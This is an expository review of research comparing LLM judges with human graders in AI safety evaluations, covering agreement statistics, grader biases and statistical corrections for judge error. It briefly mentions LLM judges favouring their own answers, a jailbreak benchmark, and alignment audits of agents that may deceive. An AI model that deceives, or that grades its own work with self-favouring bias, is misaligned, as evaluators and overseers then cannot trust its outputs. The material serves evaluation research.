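A large panel of raters makes it easier to tell an automated grader's peculiarities from noise in the human ratings. *Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) used DICES, a dataset of 350 conversations with an early Google chatbot. The same 112 crowd workers had rated every conversation, marking it unsafe if they saw harm, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation or increased polarisation. The reference score for each conversation was the share of workers who marked it unsafe.

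| Rater | Correlation with the reference |
|---|---|
| Median crowd worker | 0.51 |
| GPT-4, rating each conversation safe or unsafe | 0.59 |
| Average of three random crowd workers | 0.72 |

GPT-4 graded better than about four in five individual crowd workers, but worse than three workers together. Replacing a single worker with GPT-4 would probably not have made a developer's grading worse, but replacing a panel of three would have.

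When Movva and colleagues split the workers at random into two halves, the two halves' average ratings correlated at 0.95, so chance explains little of the gap between GPT-4 and the panel. GPT-4 rated as safe 27 conversations that most workers rated unsafe. In 17 of these, a user had asked for medical, legal, financial or personal advice and received an innocuous reply. GPT-4 rated as unsafe 21 conversations that most workers rated safe. In 15 of those, the chatbot had made a biased statement, such as a flattering stereotype, or had answered a hateful remark neutrally.

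The workers were stricter about advice and GPT-4 was stricter about prejudice, and neither was plainly wrong. A developer could bring their ratings closer by rewriting the rubric, but would first have to decide whose standard to adopt. Averaging the workers' ratings also hides differences between groups, and GPT-4 could not predict which conversations Black, Asian or Latinx workers would rate differently from white workers.

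### RAND's five grading methods

Specialist subjects were harder for early judges. Dev and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Szymanski and colleagues, in which judges' scores correlated poorly with those of experts. Their own study for RAND tried five ways of instructing a judge:

- **Single rubric:** the judge receives the task, the rubric and the answer in one prompt.
- **Metaprompting:** a model first rewrites the rubric in more detail, with examples and a role for the judge.
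- **List of items:** the judge decides separately whether each required element is present, and the points are the sum.
- **Criteria decomposition:** a model splits the rubric into smaller criteria, and an algorithm chooses their weights.
- **Prompt optimisation:** a program called DSPy repeatedly rewrites the instructions to reduce errors on artificial examples.

The researchers tested these methods with five models, although criteria decomposition and the list of items each applied to only two of the four sets of answers. They measured error as the average distance between the judge's grade and the experts' grade, as a percentage of the scale. The table gives the error for the single rubric.

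| Answers | Source of the reference grades | GPT-4.1 | Weaker automated grader | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 235 school essays | Two or three experienced graders | 13.4% | 28.6% | 15.9% |
| 48 biology answers | Three biologists | 12.0% | – | 18.7% |
| 596 answers to harmful requests | Three people | 9.8% | 34.6% | – |
| 70 attempts by AI agents to order DNA | One biologist per attempt | 3.8% | 12.9% | – |

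The single rubric was usually the best method or close to it. In the formal tests, it reduced the error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with weaker automated graders, not with people. Those graders were GPT-4.1 nano, a smaller version of GPT-4.1, for the DNA orders and Prometheus, an older open model trained specially for grading, for the harmful requests.

More elaborate instructions often made the grades worse. On the harmful requests, the five models had errors of 10% to 15% with the single rubric and 44% to 52% after metaprompting. GPT-4.1's error rose to 47% after prompt optimisation, possibly because the program had fitted the instructions too closely to the artificial examples. A safety report that names the judge model but not its instructions therefore omits much of what determines the quality of the grades.

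In the small pilot with non-experts, Dev and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's error was 3 points lower than the non-experts' on the essays and 1.5 points lower on biology, after adjusting for differences between individual graders. Only the essay difference was statistically significant, and both were smaller than the pilot could reliably detect (about 3.5 points for the essays and 8 for biology). The pilot supports the claim that GPT-4.1 roughly matches non-experts at less than a thousandth of the price, but it is weak evidence that GPT-4.1 is better.

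No non-experts graded the harmful requests, so the study can't show whether an automated judge or a crowd worker would be better at the only task directly about safety. The average error also counts a dangerous answer marked safe the same as a safe answer marked dangerous. On the harmful requests, three people each voted 0 or 1, and GPT-4.1 was off by about 0.3 votes on average, which could mean small errors on many answers or large errors on a few.

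Dev and colleagues suspect that some of the remaining error comes from wrong expert grades and ambiguous questions. If so, even a perfect judge would still show some error on these sets, and better judges will soon be hard to tell apart.

### A judge that matches people

The clearest evidence that automated graders match people comes from reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash score both the reasoning and the final answers for 20 kinds of harm, from physical injury to election interference, on a severity scale from 1 to 5. Three people scored 80 of the same texts, which gave 1,600 scores per grader.

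| Measure | Two people | A judge and a person | Two judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, reasoning | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Correlation, final answers | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Kappa for unsafe or not, reasoning | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Kappa for unsafe or not, final answers | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The two automated judges agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with one another. The judges come from different companies, and they agreed with each other only about as much as they agreed with people, so they don't seem to have shared a standard that differed from people's.

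Eighty texts are a small sample, and the 1,600 scores are not independent, because each text accounts for 20 of them. Many of those 20 were probably easy to assign, since a question about poisoning someone has little to do with software piracy. Li, Hou and colleagues also balanced the sample between different kinds of failure and safe texts, so kappa could be lower in a test where only a few answers per thousand are unsafe.

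### Weak agreement about harm in counselling

Agreement was much weaker on whether a chatbot had harmed someone in a counselling session. In *MHSafeEval*, Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) simulated clients who tried to draw chatbots into harmful behaviour, such as encouraging dependency or making clients doubt their own perceptions. GPT-4o-mini rated severity from 1 to 5, and scores of 2 or more counted as harmful. Two experts independently judged 100 of the dialogues.

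Lee and colleagues leave out dialogues on which an expert was neutral. Their percentages are enough to work out the number of dialogues behind each result:

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and expert: harmful | 75 | 63 |
| Judge: harmful, expert: not | 5 | 14 |
| Judge: not, expert: harmful | 7 | 4 |
| Judge and expert: not harmful | 4 | 9 |
| Raw agreement | 86.8% | 80.0% |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.39 |

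The judge's raw agreement with the set of dialogues that both experts considered harmful was 77.9%, and its kappa was 0.34. Lee and colleagues describe the alignment as strong, but the raw percentages mostly reflect how common harm was in the sample. A grader that called every dialogue harmful would have agreed with expert A 90% of the time, more often than the judge did.

The judge flagged more than nine in ten of the dialogues that either expert found harmful. But its specificity, the share of harmless dialogues it labelled harmless, was low, at four of nine by expert A's ratings and nine of 23 by expert B's. These numbers are small, and dialogues designed to provoke harm are harder to identify as harmless than ordinary ones. Still, if the judge performed this badly in normal use, where harm is much rarer, most of its warnings would be false alarms.

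The experts probably found the question difficult too. Lee and colleagues don't report how often the two experts agreed, but the counts imply that they disagreed on at least 16 of the 86 dialogues they both rated, so their raw agreement was at most 81% and their kappa at most about 0.41. The automated judge's kappa of 0.33 to 0.39 is low, but it may be close to what a third expert would have achieved. Replacing the judge with one counsellor would not necessarily make the results more reproducible.

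A second judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, agreed with GPT-4o-mini on only 41% to 62% of replies, depending on the chatbot. Random guessing would produce about 50% agreement. The share of replies reported as harmful could therefore depend heavily on which judge is used.

### The right order at the wrong level

In a study of chemical and biological risk, human disagreement can't explain the automated judge's errors. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to score models from 0 to 100 on defence and harm. The defence score measures how well a model resists repeated attempts to obtain dangerous help, so higher is better. The harm score measures how usable the dangerous content is when the model does help, so lower is better. Three experts in chemical and biological safety also scored 50 dialogues for defence and 50 answers for harm, without seeing the judge's scores or the models'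 names.

| | Defence | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among the experts (intraclass correlation) | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Rank correlation between the judge and the experts' average | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Intraclass correlation between the judge and the experts' average | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Experts' average score | 58.7 | 42.0 |
| Judge's average score | 82.5 | 60.4 |
| Difference | +23.8 | +18.4 |

The judge ranked the answers in roughly the same order as the experts did, especially for defence, but gave far higher scores. This gap lowers the intraclass correlation but not the rank correlation. Because a high score is good for defence and bad for harm, the judge's high scores made models look safer on the defence scale and more dangerous on the harm scale.

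If the judge adds 24 points to every score, the extra points cancel out when an evaluator compares two models, but not when comparing one model with a fixed limit. Suppose a regulator required a defence score of at least 70, on the experts' scale. The 50 dialogues would pass with the judge's average of 82.5 and fail with the experts' 58.7. If the regulator also capped the harm score at 50, the answers would exceed that cap by the judge's scores but not by the experts'.

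The judge overestimates safety most on the dialogues that it rates unsafe. Its defence scores were 17 points above the experts' on dialogues it rated safe, 31 points above on borderline ones and 40 points above on unsafe ones. Subtracting the average gap of 23.8 points from every score would still leave the unsafe dialogues about 16 points above the experts' scores and the safe ones about 7 points below. The judge therefore makes good and bad models look more alike than they are, even when it ranks them correctly. Jin and colleagues estimate that for 95% of individual dialogues, the judge's score lies between 28 points below the experts' and 75 points above it.

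Jin and colleagues therefore use the judge to compare models, not to measure absolute risk. Even these comparisons are limited, because the rank correlation for harm is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 0.79) and describes the order of individual answers, not whole models. The order of models may be more reliable, since averaging over many answers reduces random errors. But averaging doesn't help if the judge favours some models over others, and Goel and colleagues found that judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own.

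Using experts doesn't guarantee scores at the right level either. The three experts' average scores for defence were 62.9, 62.1 and 51.2. The strictest expert scored in steps of five and never used the top of the scale for harm. If the limit were 60, two experts would pass the dialogues and the third would fail them. A rule with a numerical limit therefore has to specify who grades and how to combine their scores, whether or not a machine is involved. Still, the gap between the strictest expert and the other two was only about half the gap between the judge and the experts' average.

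### The same average without the same verdicts

At Westminster City Council, two people and GPT-4.1 nano graded 118 test conversations with a chatbot meant to answer residents' questions. The two people agreed almost perfectly on toxicity, relevance and refusals, with a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.97. They agreed less on whether the chatbot's messages contained anything risky or harmful, with an alpha of about 0.65.

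Knights and colleagues then tested whether the judge gave higher or lower scores than the people. On six of seven criteria, including both safety criteria for the chatbot, they found no significant difference and some evidence that the averages were the same. On the seventh, conciseness, the judge's odds of giving a higher score were about a sixth of a person's.

People and a judge can give the same average rating while disagreeing about individual answers, as in the earlier invented example where each marked 2% of answers unsafe. The council's comparison is therefore good evidence that the judge was about as strict as people, but weak evidence that it can recognise a harmful message.

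The council's team then had the judge grade all 865 test conversations, and 98.6% had no safety flag. The 118 conversations alone were too few for either the human grades or the judge's to establish whether the chatbot met a 95% standard, but with all 865, the judge's figure was clearly above it. The larger sample reduces the role of chance, but it doesn't correct for any kind of harm the judge consistently misses.

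### Differences between kinds of judgment

Comparing these studies can't show how much the subject matter affects agreement, because the judges, rubrics and human graders also differ. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared scores from the same twelve graduate students and six language models on 25 items from each of six datasets. On a scale from 0 to 5, the intraclass correlation between the students' average and the models' average was 0.89 for moral choices and 0.86 for hate speech, but only 0.57 for the truthfulness of answers, 0.58 for summaries and 0.52 for open-ended chat.

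The students' averages were reliable on all six datasets, at 0.88 or higher, so human disagreement doesn't explain the low figures. Agreement among the models was only 0.57 on summaries and 0.63 on chat answers. On truthfulness, they agreed more with one another (0.82) than with the students. Li, Zhao and colleagues point out that such answers are hard to score without more context or a reference answer.

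These figures are for averages of 12 people and six models, which hide individual errors. Across all six datasets, a single model's agreement with the students' average ranged from 0.60 for Mistral 7B, a small open model, to 0.82 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o-mini, the judge in the studies of counselling and of chemical and biological risk, is also small, and much stronger models are now available. Its errors show what can go wrong when nobody has compared a judge with experts, but they don't show the limit of what current models can do.

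How hard it is to judge an agent depends on the question. GPT-4.1 came closest to the experts on the DNA orders, where it had to decide how far the agent had got with its task from a long record containing concrete steps it could check. In an alignment audit, which examines whether a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, a grader may instead have to decide whether an agent deceived someone, and that depends on what the agent knew and was trying to do. The low error on DNA orders is little evidence of how well a grader would do this. Scoring written reasoning, as in *Chain of Risk*, is somewhat closer to the task, and there the people agreed less with one another than they did about final answers.

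The table sorts the results by what the judge's grades can support. A dash means the study gives no comparable figure for agreement between people.

| Harm and question | People with one another | Judge with people | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty kinds of harm: how severe is the text? (Li, Hou and colleagues) | Kappa 0.62 to 0.68 | Kappa 0.71 to 0.74 | High, as good as between people |
| Hate speech and moral choices (Li, Zhao and colleagues) | Panel reliability 0.95 | Intraclass correlation 0.86 to 0.89 | High for averages of several graders |
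| Harmful requests: did the model comply? (Dev and colleagues) | – | Average error 9.8% | Close on average, direction of errors unclear |
| DNA orders: how far did the agent get? (Dev and colleagues) | – | Average error 3.8% | Close, for concrete steps |
| Council chatbot: is a message risky? (Knights and colleagues) | Alpha about 0.65 | No significant difference in averages | Similar level, individual verdicts untested |
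| Chemical and biological misuse: does the model resist? (Jin and colleagues) | Intraclass correlation 0.91 | Rank correlation 0.78, 23.8 points too high | Only the order holds |
| Chemical and biological misuse: how usable is the content? (Jin and colleagues) | Intraclass correlation 0.85 | Rank correlation 0.63, 18.4 points too high | Only a rough order holds |
| Sensitive conversations: is the reply safe? (Movva and colleagues) | Median worker with the panel 0.51 | GPT-4 with the panel 0.59 | Better than one worker, worse than three |
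| Truthfulness without an answer key (Li, Zhao and colleagues) | Panel reliability 0.88 | Intraclass correlation 0.57 | Weak |
| Counselling: did the chatbot do harm? (Lee and colleagues) | Kappa at most about 0.41 | Kappa 0.33 to 0.39 | Fails on harmless dialogues, and experts disagree too |

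## Tests of how stable automated and human graders are

Expert grades are expensive and sometimes wrong, but researchers can also test a grader without them. They change an answer's language, wording or tone but keep its meaning, and have the same grader score both versions. If the two verdicts differ, at least one is wrong, though the test doesn't show which.

A grader can pass this test and still be useless, for instance by marking every answer safe. The test also works only if the meaning stays the same. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) altered only spelling and punctuation. Translations and paraphrases are more realistic, but they are more likely to change the meaning.

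### Six judges in six languages

Researchers at Canada's National Research Council and IMDA, the Singapore government's media and technology agency, ran such a test in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*. They had GPT-4o-mini answer 356 requests. Three hundred were variations on 50 requests for advice in regulated fields, such as finance, or for decisions about people, such as whom to hire. The other 56 concerned overt harms such as violence, self-harm and crime.

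Google Translate turned the English requests and answers into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi. GPT-4o-mini also rewrote each answer about regulated topics in ten ways, for example more formally or with the verdict at the end. Six LLM judges then decided whether each answer refused the request, was safe, was helpful, explained itself, contained warnings and took the user's culture into account.

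The table shows how well each judge agreed with itself about whether an answer was safe. Each cell gives Krippendorff's alpha, with raw agreement in brackets.

| Judge | Regulated topics, six languages | Regulated topics, reworded | Overt harms, six languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.46 (87.25%) | 0.34 (77.90%) | 0.80 (94.67%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | undefined (100%) | 0.13 (98.86%) | 0.50 (84.61%) |
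| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.58 (80.04%) | 0.65 (84.84%) | 0.76 (93.82%) |
| Command-A | 0.09 (98.67%) | 0.08 (98.37%) | 0.37 (94.62%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.51 (98.07%) | 0.49 (97.52%) | 0.79 (97.39%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.29 (98.75%) | 0.63 (98.17%) | 0.75 (95.47%) |

On regulated topics, Command-A gave the same verdict in different languages 98.67% of the time, but its alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.09. Its verdicts differed 1.33% of the time, and an alpha of 0.09 implies that they would have differed 1.46% of the time by chance. That chance rate would result if Command-A gave its rarer verdict about 13 times in 1,800. When it gave that verdict in one language, it gave it again in another language only about one time in ten.

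The rarer verdict was almost certainly "unsafe", the one a safety test is meant to find, so the high raw agreement is not very reassuring. But the alpha is not very reliable either, because it depends on about 13 verdicts.

Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest raw agreement across languages on these topics but the highest alpha. It rated most of the answers unsafe and many safe, so less of its agreement came from repeating one label. Its verdicts in any two languages still differed on about one answer in five. GPT-4o-mini gave every answer the same verdict in every language, so alpha can't be calculated. Its verdicts were perfectly stable, but the researchers couldn't use them to tell which answers were safer.

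On overt harms, four judges had alphas between 0.75 and 0.80. GPT-4o-mini had mostly refused these requests or replied with standard disclaimers, and a refusal is easy to recognise in any language. Partly helpful answers would have been harder to grade, so the alphas may not mean that the judges understand violence better than finance.

Some of the instability on reworded answers may be justified, because several rewrites made a recommendation firmer or more hesitant, and a hesitant hiring recommendation could reasonably count as safer. The researchers found clearer mistakes when they read some of Gemini's verdicts in English and Hindi. Gemini was better at detecting what an answer contained than what was missing. In one case, it rated the Hindi version unsafe for lacking a warning but rated the English original safe, although that lacked one too.

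The judges disagreed with one another more than with themselves. For the English answers on regulated topics, alpha among the six judges was −0.04, compared with 0.60 on overt harms. Haiku often wrote that a language model should not give advice on regulated topics at all. This is a defensible definition of safety, but the other judges evidently did not apply it.

### Tone, length and order

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested whether style sways judges choosing the safer of two answers. In one test, 11 judges compared an answer with a copy that differed only in style, so the right verdict was a tie. Nine judges favoured copies with apologetic phrasing, by margins of 39 to 97 percentage points. One judge favoured the copies without it by 49 points, and one hardly reacted. Models often apologise when they refuse a dangerous request, so the judges may have learned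 to associate apologies with safety.

The effects were smaller in a more realistic test with answers from two different models. Apologetic phrasing changed a model's share of wins by up to 15 points, and verbose phrasing by less than 2.5. The order of the two answers had the largest effect, up to 29 points. Evaluators can largely cancel this effect by showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results.

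The judges agreed with the majority of the three human annotators on 62% to 71% of pairs, but judges that agreed with people more often were not reliably less swayed by style. Suppose 80% of the safe answers in a human-graded dataset contain an apology. A judge that looks only for apologies will often agree with people on that dataset but do badly on one without apologies. High agreement with experts on one test is therefore weaker evidence of how a judge will do on the next test than it seems, especially if the tested models write differently.

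Some judges also gave different verdicts on identical input. GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its verdicts on a second run, although no judge's overall result changed by more than 0.6 points. A jury of three judges, chosen partly for their opposing biases, was steadier than most single judges, but apologies and presentation order still affected its verdicts.

These 11 judges date from 2023 and 2024. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven somewhat newer ones. Each scored answers from 1 to 10 before and after changes in presentation. Unfavourable changes lowered the average score by 0.36 points (GPT-4.1) to 0.94 points (a Qwen model), while favourable changes raised it by at most 0.24.

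Xu and colleagues also had people rate answers with changes in tone or length, and the raters found no significant loss of quality. But people did not rate the other five kinds of change, including the one that lowered a judge's scores most in the detailed results.

### Judges that keep their own idea of safety

A good grader responds only to changes that matter, so if evaluators rewrite the definition of harm, some verdicts should change. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave 13 LLM judges unusual policies for classifying users' requests. One policy treated any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another treated even neutral questions about sensitive topics, such as where to find resources on self-harm, as unsafe.

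On requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts to comply, but they changed 5% on average. Their accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points.

Three further experiments suggest why. Most judges classified every request correctly under a policy that treated only ball sports as unsafe, so they could follow an odd instruction. The judges adapted more than twice as well when Alloula and colleagues kept the two unusual policies but called the categories 1 and 2 instead of safe and unsafe. When the judges received no policy, their accuracy measured against the ordinary policy changed by at most two percentage points. They seem to have relied on what they had learned about safety in training, which happened to match the ordinary policy.

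The automated graders used new facts more readily. Explaining slang that had appeared after their training raised their average F1 score by 0.06. The F1 score accounts for both missed harms and false alarms.

A developer with a conventional definition of harm may never notice this rigidity. It matters more to a regulator with its own definition, or to a school that wants to treat any request about alcohol as unsafe. The people who write a rubric control the values used in grading only if the grader follows it. Agreement with people on a standard test does not show whether the grader follows the rubric, and Alloula and colleagues found no consistent relationship between a judge's accuracy and its ability to adapt.

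Human reviewers might not adapt perfectly to unusual policies either. Alloula and colleagues derived the correct verdicts from people's labels of each request's topic and severity, but did not have people apply the policies themselves. A reviewer who has treated self-harm as a sensitive topic for years might struggle to mark every mention of it safe.

### Self-preference

An LLM judge may favour its own answers, but this is hard to establish because those answers may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores for its own answers with trusted assessments of the same answers, and counts only the difference as bias.

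An LLM judge that gets a hard question wrong will probably also miss the same mistake in another model's answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers a wrong answer from an equally capable model, and counts only the excess as self-preference.

The Canadian and Singaporean data show why such a baseline matters. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the answers and, as a judge, gave every answer on regulated topics the same verdict, presumably "safe". This may not be favouritism, because the figures for Command-A, Llama and Gemma, which wrote none of the answers, imply that they also gave a single verdict to about 98% or more of them.

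Some self-preference remains after such checks. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found it even when judges scored answers against a rubric. The paper expresses it as a ratio, where 1 means no self-preference. Among the answers whose wording was most familiar to the judge, the ratio was 1.48 for programming tasks but only 1.03 for health questions. On programming tasks, it rose to 1.88 for answers the judge recognised as its own.

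*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labels alone can push scores up or down. Evaluators can reduce this bias by removing the author's name, though a recognisable style is harder to remove. Using a judge from another company prevents a model from grading its own work, and probably also avoids the preference for models of the same family that *Who Judges Matters* (2026) discusses. The judge may still favour models whose mistakes resemble its own, as Goel and colleagues found.

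### Separating bias from noise

Low agreement between a person and a judge can mean that they rank the items differently, or only that one scores more harshly than the other. In the earlier example, the harsh person gave scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the lenient judge gave 3, 4, 5 and 6. Alpha, calculated from squared differences, is only 0.22 for these scores, but it rises to 1 if the evaluator subtracts two points from each of the judge's scores.

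A second judge scores the same answers 3, 2, 1 and 4. Alpha is about as low, at 0.30, but this judge's average is already the same as the person's. Its errors look like noise, with no constant bias to subtract as there was for the first judge.

Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, developed a statistical framework at the UK AI Security Institute to separate the two. It treats each score as the result of several influences that add up on an underlying scale:

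φ = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × model

The variable "grader" is +1 for the LLM judge and −1 for the person, so 2β₁ is the difference in leniency between them. The variable "model" codes the two tested models in the same way. The thresholds that convert φ into a grade from 1 to 10 are estimated, because the step from 5 to 6 may be larger than the step from 9 to 10. The method gives a range of plausible values for each influence, so an evaluator can tell whether ten or 100 graded answers are enough to establish a bias.

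Evaluators can add a term for each pair of grader and model to check for self-preference, and a term for each pair of grader and question to look for where graders diverge. With several people and several automated judges, the framework holds both to the same standard by estimating how strict each grader is and whether the two groups differ on average.

In one example, Dubois and colleagues found that alpha between the graders was below zero but rose substantially after they removed each grader's general leniency, so most of the disagreement had come from constant differences in strictness. Because they simulated all their data, the examples show that the method can recover a known pattern, but not how biased real judges are.

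Real biases are often uneven. Jin and colleagues' judge, for example, overrated models' resistance to misuse most on the dialogues it rated unsafe. A single term for leniency would miss this pattern, but a more detailed statistical model could include it.

### Order effects, fatigue and drift in people

Human graders' verdicts also depend on things that should not matter, such as the order of questions. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an experiment by Beck and colleagues in which annotators labelled tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Annotators found hate speech in 46.6% of tweets when asked about it first, but in 39.3% when asked about it second. A developer using human graders could therefore change a published rate by seven points by reordering the questions.

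The texts a grader has just read can also affect the next score. One annotator for the *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that after several highly subjective texts, the next ones tended to get lower subjectivity scores. A grader who has just read ten sets of instructions for explosives might similarly find a borderline answer harmless.

A simple check for drift is to show people the same item twice without telling them. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical device in research papers, did this with 80 items. One annotator changed 19 labels (24%) and the other changed 13 (16%). The second annotator also labelled 5.6% of passages from 2026 papers "annoying" in one batch and 10.0% in another on a different day. A microbiologist grading a laboratory protocol may well be more consistent, because what counts as annoying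 is a matter of taste.

Fatigue can show up as longer runs of the same label. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three annotators' runs averaged about 1.4 or 1.5 labels at first and 1.7 to 1.9 by the sixth and seventh batches. The increase was clear for two of the three, and their long runs became more common in the batches where agreement fell most steeply. They may have stopped thinking about each item.

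A high average accuracy can hide such changes. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examined 2,571 crowd workers who each sorted 200 small images into categories. On average, they were right 94.9% of the time, but some workers' accuracy changed considerably within the session. None of these studies varied how much time people had, so they can't separate the effects of tiredness from those of time pressure.

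These results don't show whether human or automated graders are steadier. The two annotators changed 16% to 24% of labels and GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of verdicts, but their tasks were different. The studies that found LLM judges unstable don't report a matching test of people. No person graded the translated answers in the Canadian and Singaporean study, and Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had people grade the original pairs of answers but report no human grades for the altered ones.

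Two studies gave human and LLM judges the same test. *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined both without reference answers and found biases in both. *Style Over Substance* (2025) used deliberately flawed answers to compare crowd workers, experts and LLM judges. In an earlier version, crowd workers and LLM judges rated answers with factual errors higher than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Replacing the LLM judges with crowd workers would apparently not have removed that bias.

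Such comparisons are harder to run on people. An LLM judge can grade two versions of an answer in separate sessions with no memory of the first, but a person may recognise the second version and repeat the earlier grade. Researchers therefore need to leave a long gap between versions or give each version to different people. Using different people requires more graders, so that researchers can distinguish the effect of the wording from differences between graders. This may be one reason why there is so much more evidence of instability in automated graders than in human ones.

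### Whether machine error is easier to correct

A predictable error does more damage than a random one until someone corrects it. If a grader's random errors are independent, the typical error in its average score over n answers is

√(b² + σ²/n)

where b is its constant bias and σ is the typical size of its random errors. Suppose that people grade 100 answers on a scale from 0 to 100 with no bias and random errors of 20 points. Their average will typically be off by 2 points. A judge with random errors of only 5 points but a bias of 10 will be off by about 10, and grading more answers will not help. Once the evaluator subtracts the bias, though, the judge's average will be off by only 0.5 points.

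Subtracting the bias works only if it has been measured reliably and stays the same. It can change with the language, the style, the model being tested, or an update to the judge. An evaluator who measured the bias on English answers last year may make this year's Hindi scores less accurate by subtracting it. The human reference grades can also drift. If they had come from the annotator whose rate rose from 5.6% to 10.0%, the correction would have depended on which day the annotator graded.

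Some predictable errors can't be corrected by subtraction. If a judge consistently fails to apply a new policy, the evaluator can't correct its verdicts without knowing which answers the policy treats differently, and finding that out requires a person or another system to grade the answers again.

Evaluators can reduce human error by shuffling the answers, limiting session length, inserting hidden repeats and averaging several people's grades. These measures work even when nobody knows what the errors are, provided the graders don't all make the same ones. Machine error is probably easier and cheaper to correct when the kind of test is familiar, the automated judge doesn't change and someone has recently measured its bias. For a new kind of harm or an unfamiliar style of answer, several people grading separately are the safer choice, because nobody yet knows how to correct the automated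 judge's scores.

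## Using a small human-graded sample to correct automated scores

An evaluator who knows how often an automated judge errs can correct the total score without knowing which grades are wrong. People measure the error rate by grading a subset of the answers, called a validation sample. With this method, evaluators can also calculate how much accuracy human grading adds, and when it adds more than the judge does.

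### The Rogan-Gladen correction

In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for medical screening tests, which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied to LLM judges. It uses the judge's sensitivity (the share of unsafe answers it flags) and specificity (the share of safe answers it passes). The judge flags the unsafe answers it catches and the safe ones it gets wrong:

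measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose an automated judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97, and flags 4.74% of a model's answers as unsafe. The true unsafe rate is then (0.0474 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03), or 2%. Out of 10,000 answers, 200 are unsafe, and the judge flags 180 of them. It also flags 3% of the 9,800 safe answers, or 294. About 62% of the 474 flagged answers are therefore safe, although the judge grades nearly 97% of all answers correctly.

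The uncorrected rate also makes progress hard to see. If the next model halved the true rate to 1%, the measured rate would fall only to 3.87%. A model with no unsafe answers would still have a measured rate of 3%.

Some judges in use are much less accurate. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) tests whether users can get models to bypass their safeguards. Its group of automated graders missed 16.4% of hazardous answers and flagged 37.9% of safe ones, partly because the designers had tuned the group to miss few hazards. At that rate, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on 37.9% of prompts. According to the benchmark's documentation, the absolute rates should not be treated as precise. The benchmark grades systems by comparing them with a fixed reference.

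False alarms add up when a test counts an attack as successful if the judge flags any one of many attempts. If the judge in the invented example graded 100 safe answers and its errors were independent, it would have a 95% chance of flagging at least one. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) multiplied each attack's reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that were harmful. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest rate after this correction. The correction removes false alarms but, unlike the Rogan-Gladen formula, doesn't add back the harms the judge missed.

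The STREAM standard calls for developers to report how well an automated grader agrees with experts, but readers cannot correct a published rate using only a kappa or a rank correlation, because they need the counts of the grader's false positives and false negatives.

### What a small sample costs

The sensitivity and specificity are also estimates. If people found 20 unsafe answers and the judge had flagged 18 of them, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would run from about 0.70 to 0.97. In the invented example, this changes the corrected rate only moderately, to 2.6% if the sensitivity is 0.70 and 1.9% if it is 0.97.

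Specificity matters far more when harm is rare. If the judge was right about 97 of 100 safe answers, the interval runs from about 0.92 to 0.99, and the corrected rate could be anything from zero to 4.2%. With 1,000 safe answers and the same specificity, it would still run from 0.6% to 3.0%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues' formula for the variance of the corrected rate shows why:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

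Here p is the measured rate among n answers, θ the true rate, q₀ the specificity measured on m₀ safe answers, and q₁ the sensitivity measured on m₁ unsafe ones. At a true rate of 2%, the formula multiplies the uncertainty about specificity by 0.96 and the uncertainty about sensitivity by 0.0004. For this judge, their rule for dividing a fixed number of labels would label about 11 safe answers for every unsafe one.

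Lee, Zeng and colleagues also tried the correction on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. It reduced the judge's bias for all six models they examined, but the 95% intervals for the models' win rates were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. A developer could hardly use an interval that wide to show that a model stays below a strict limit.

### Choosing a sample that contains rare harms

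A random sample of 500 answers from the invented test would contain about ten unsafe ones, and the judge would have missed about one of those. People who read all 500 would learn a lot about the judge's false alarms but almost nothing about the kinds of harm it misses.

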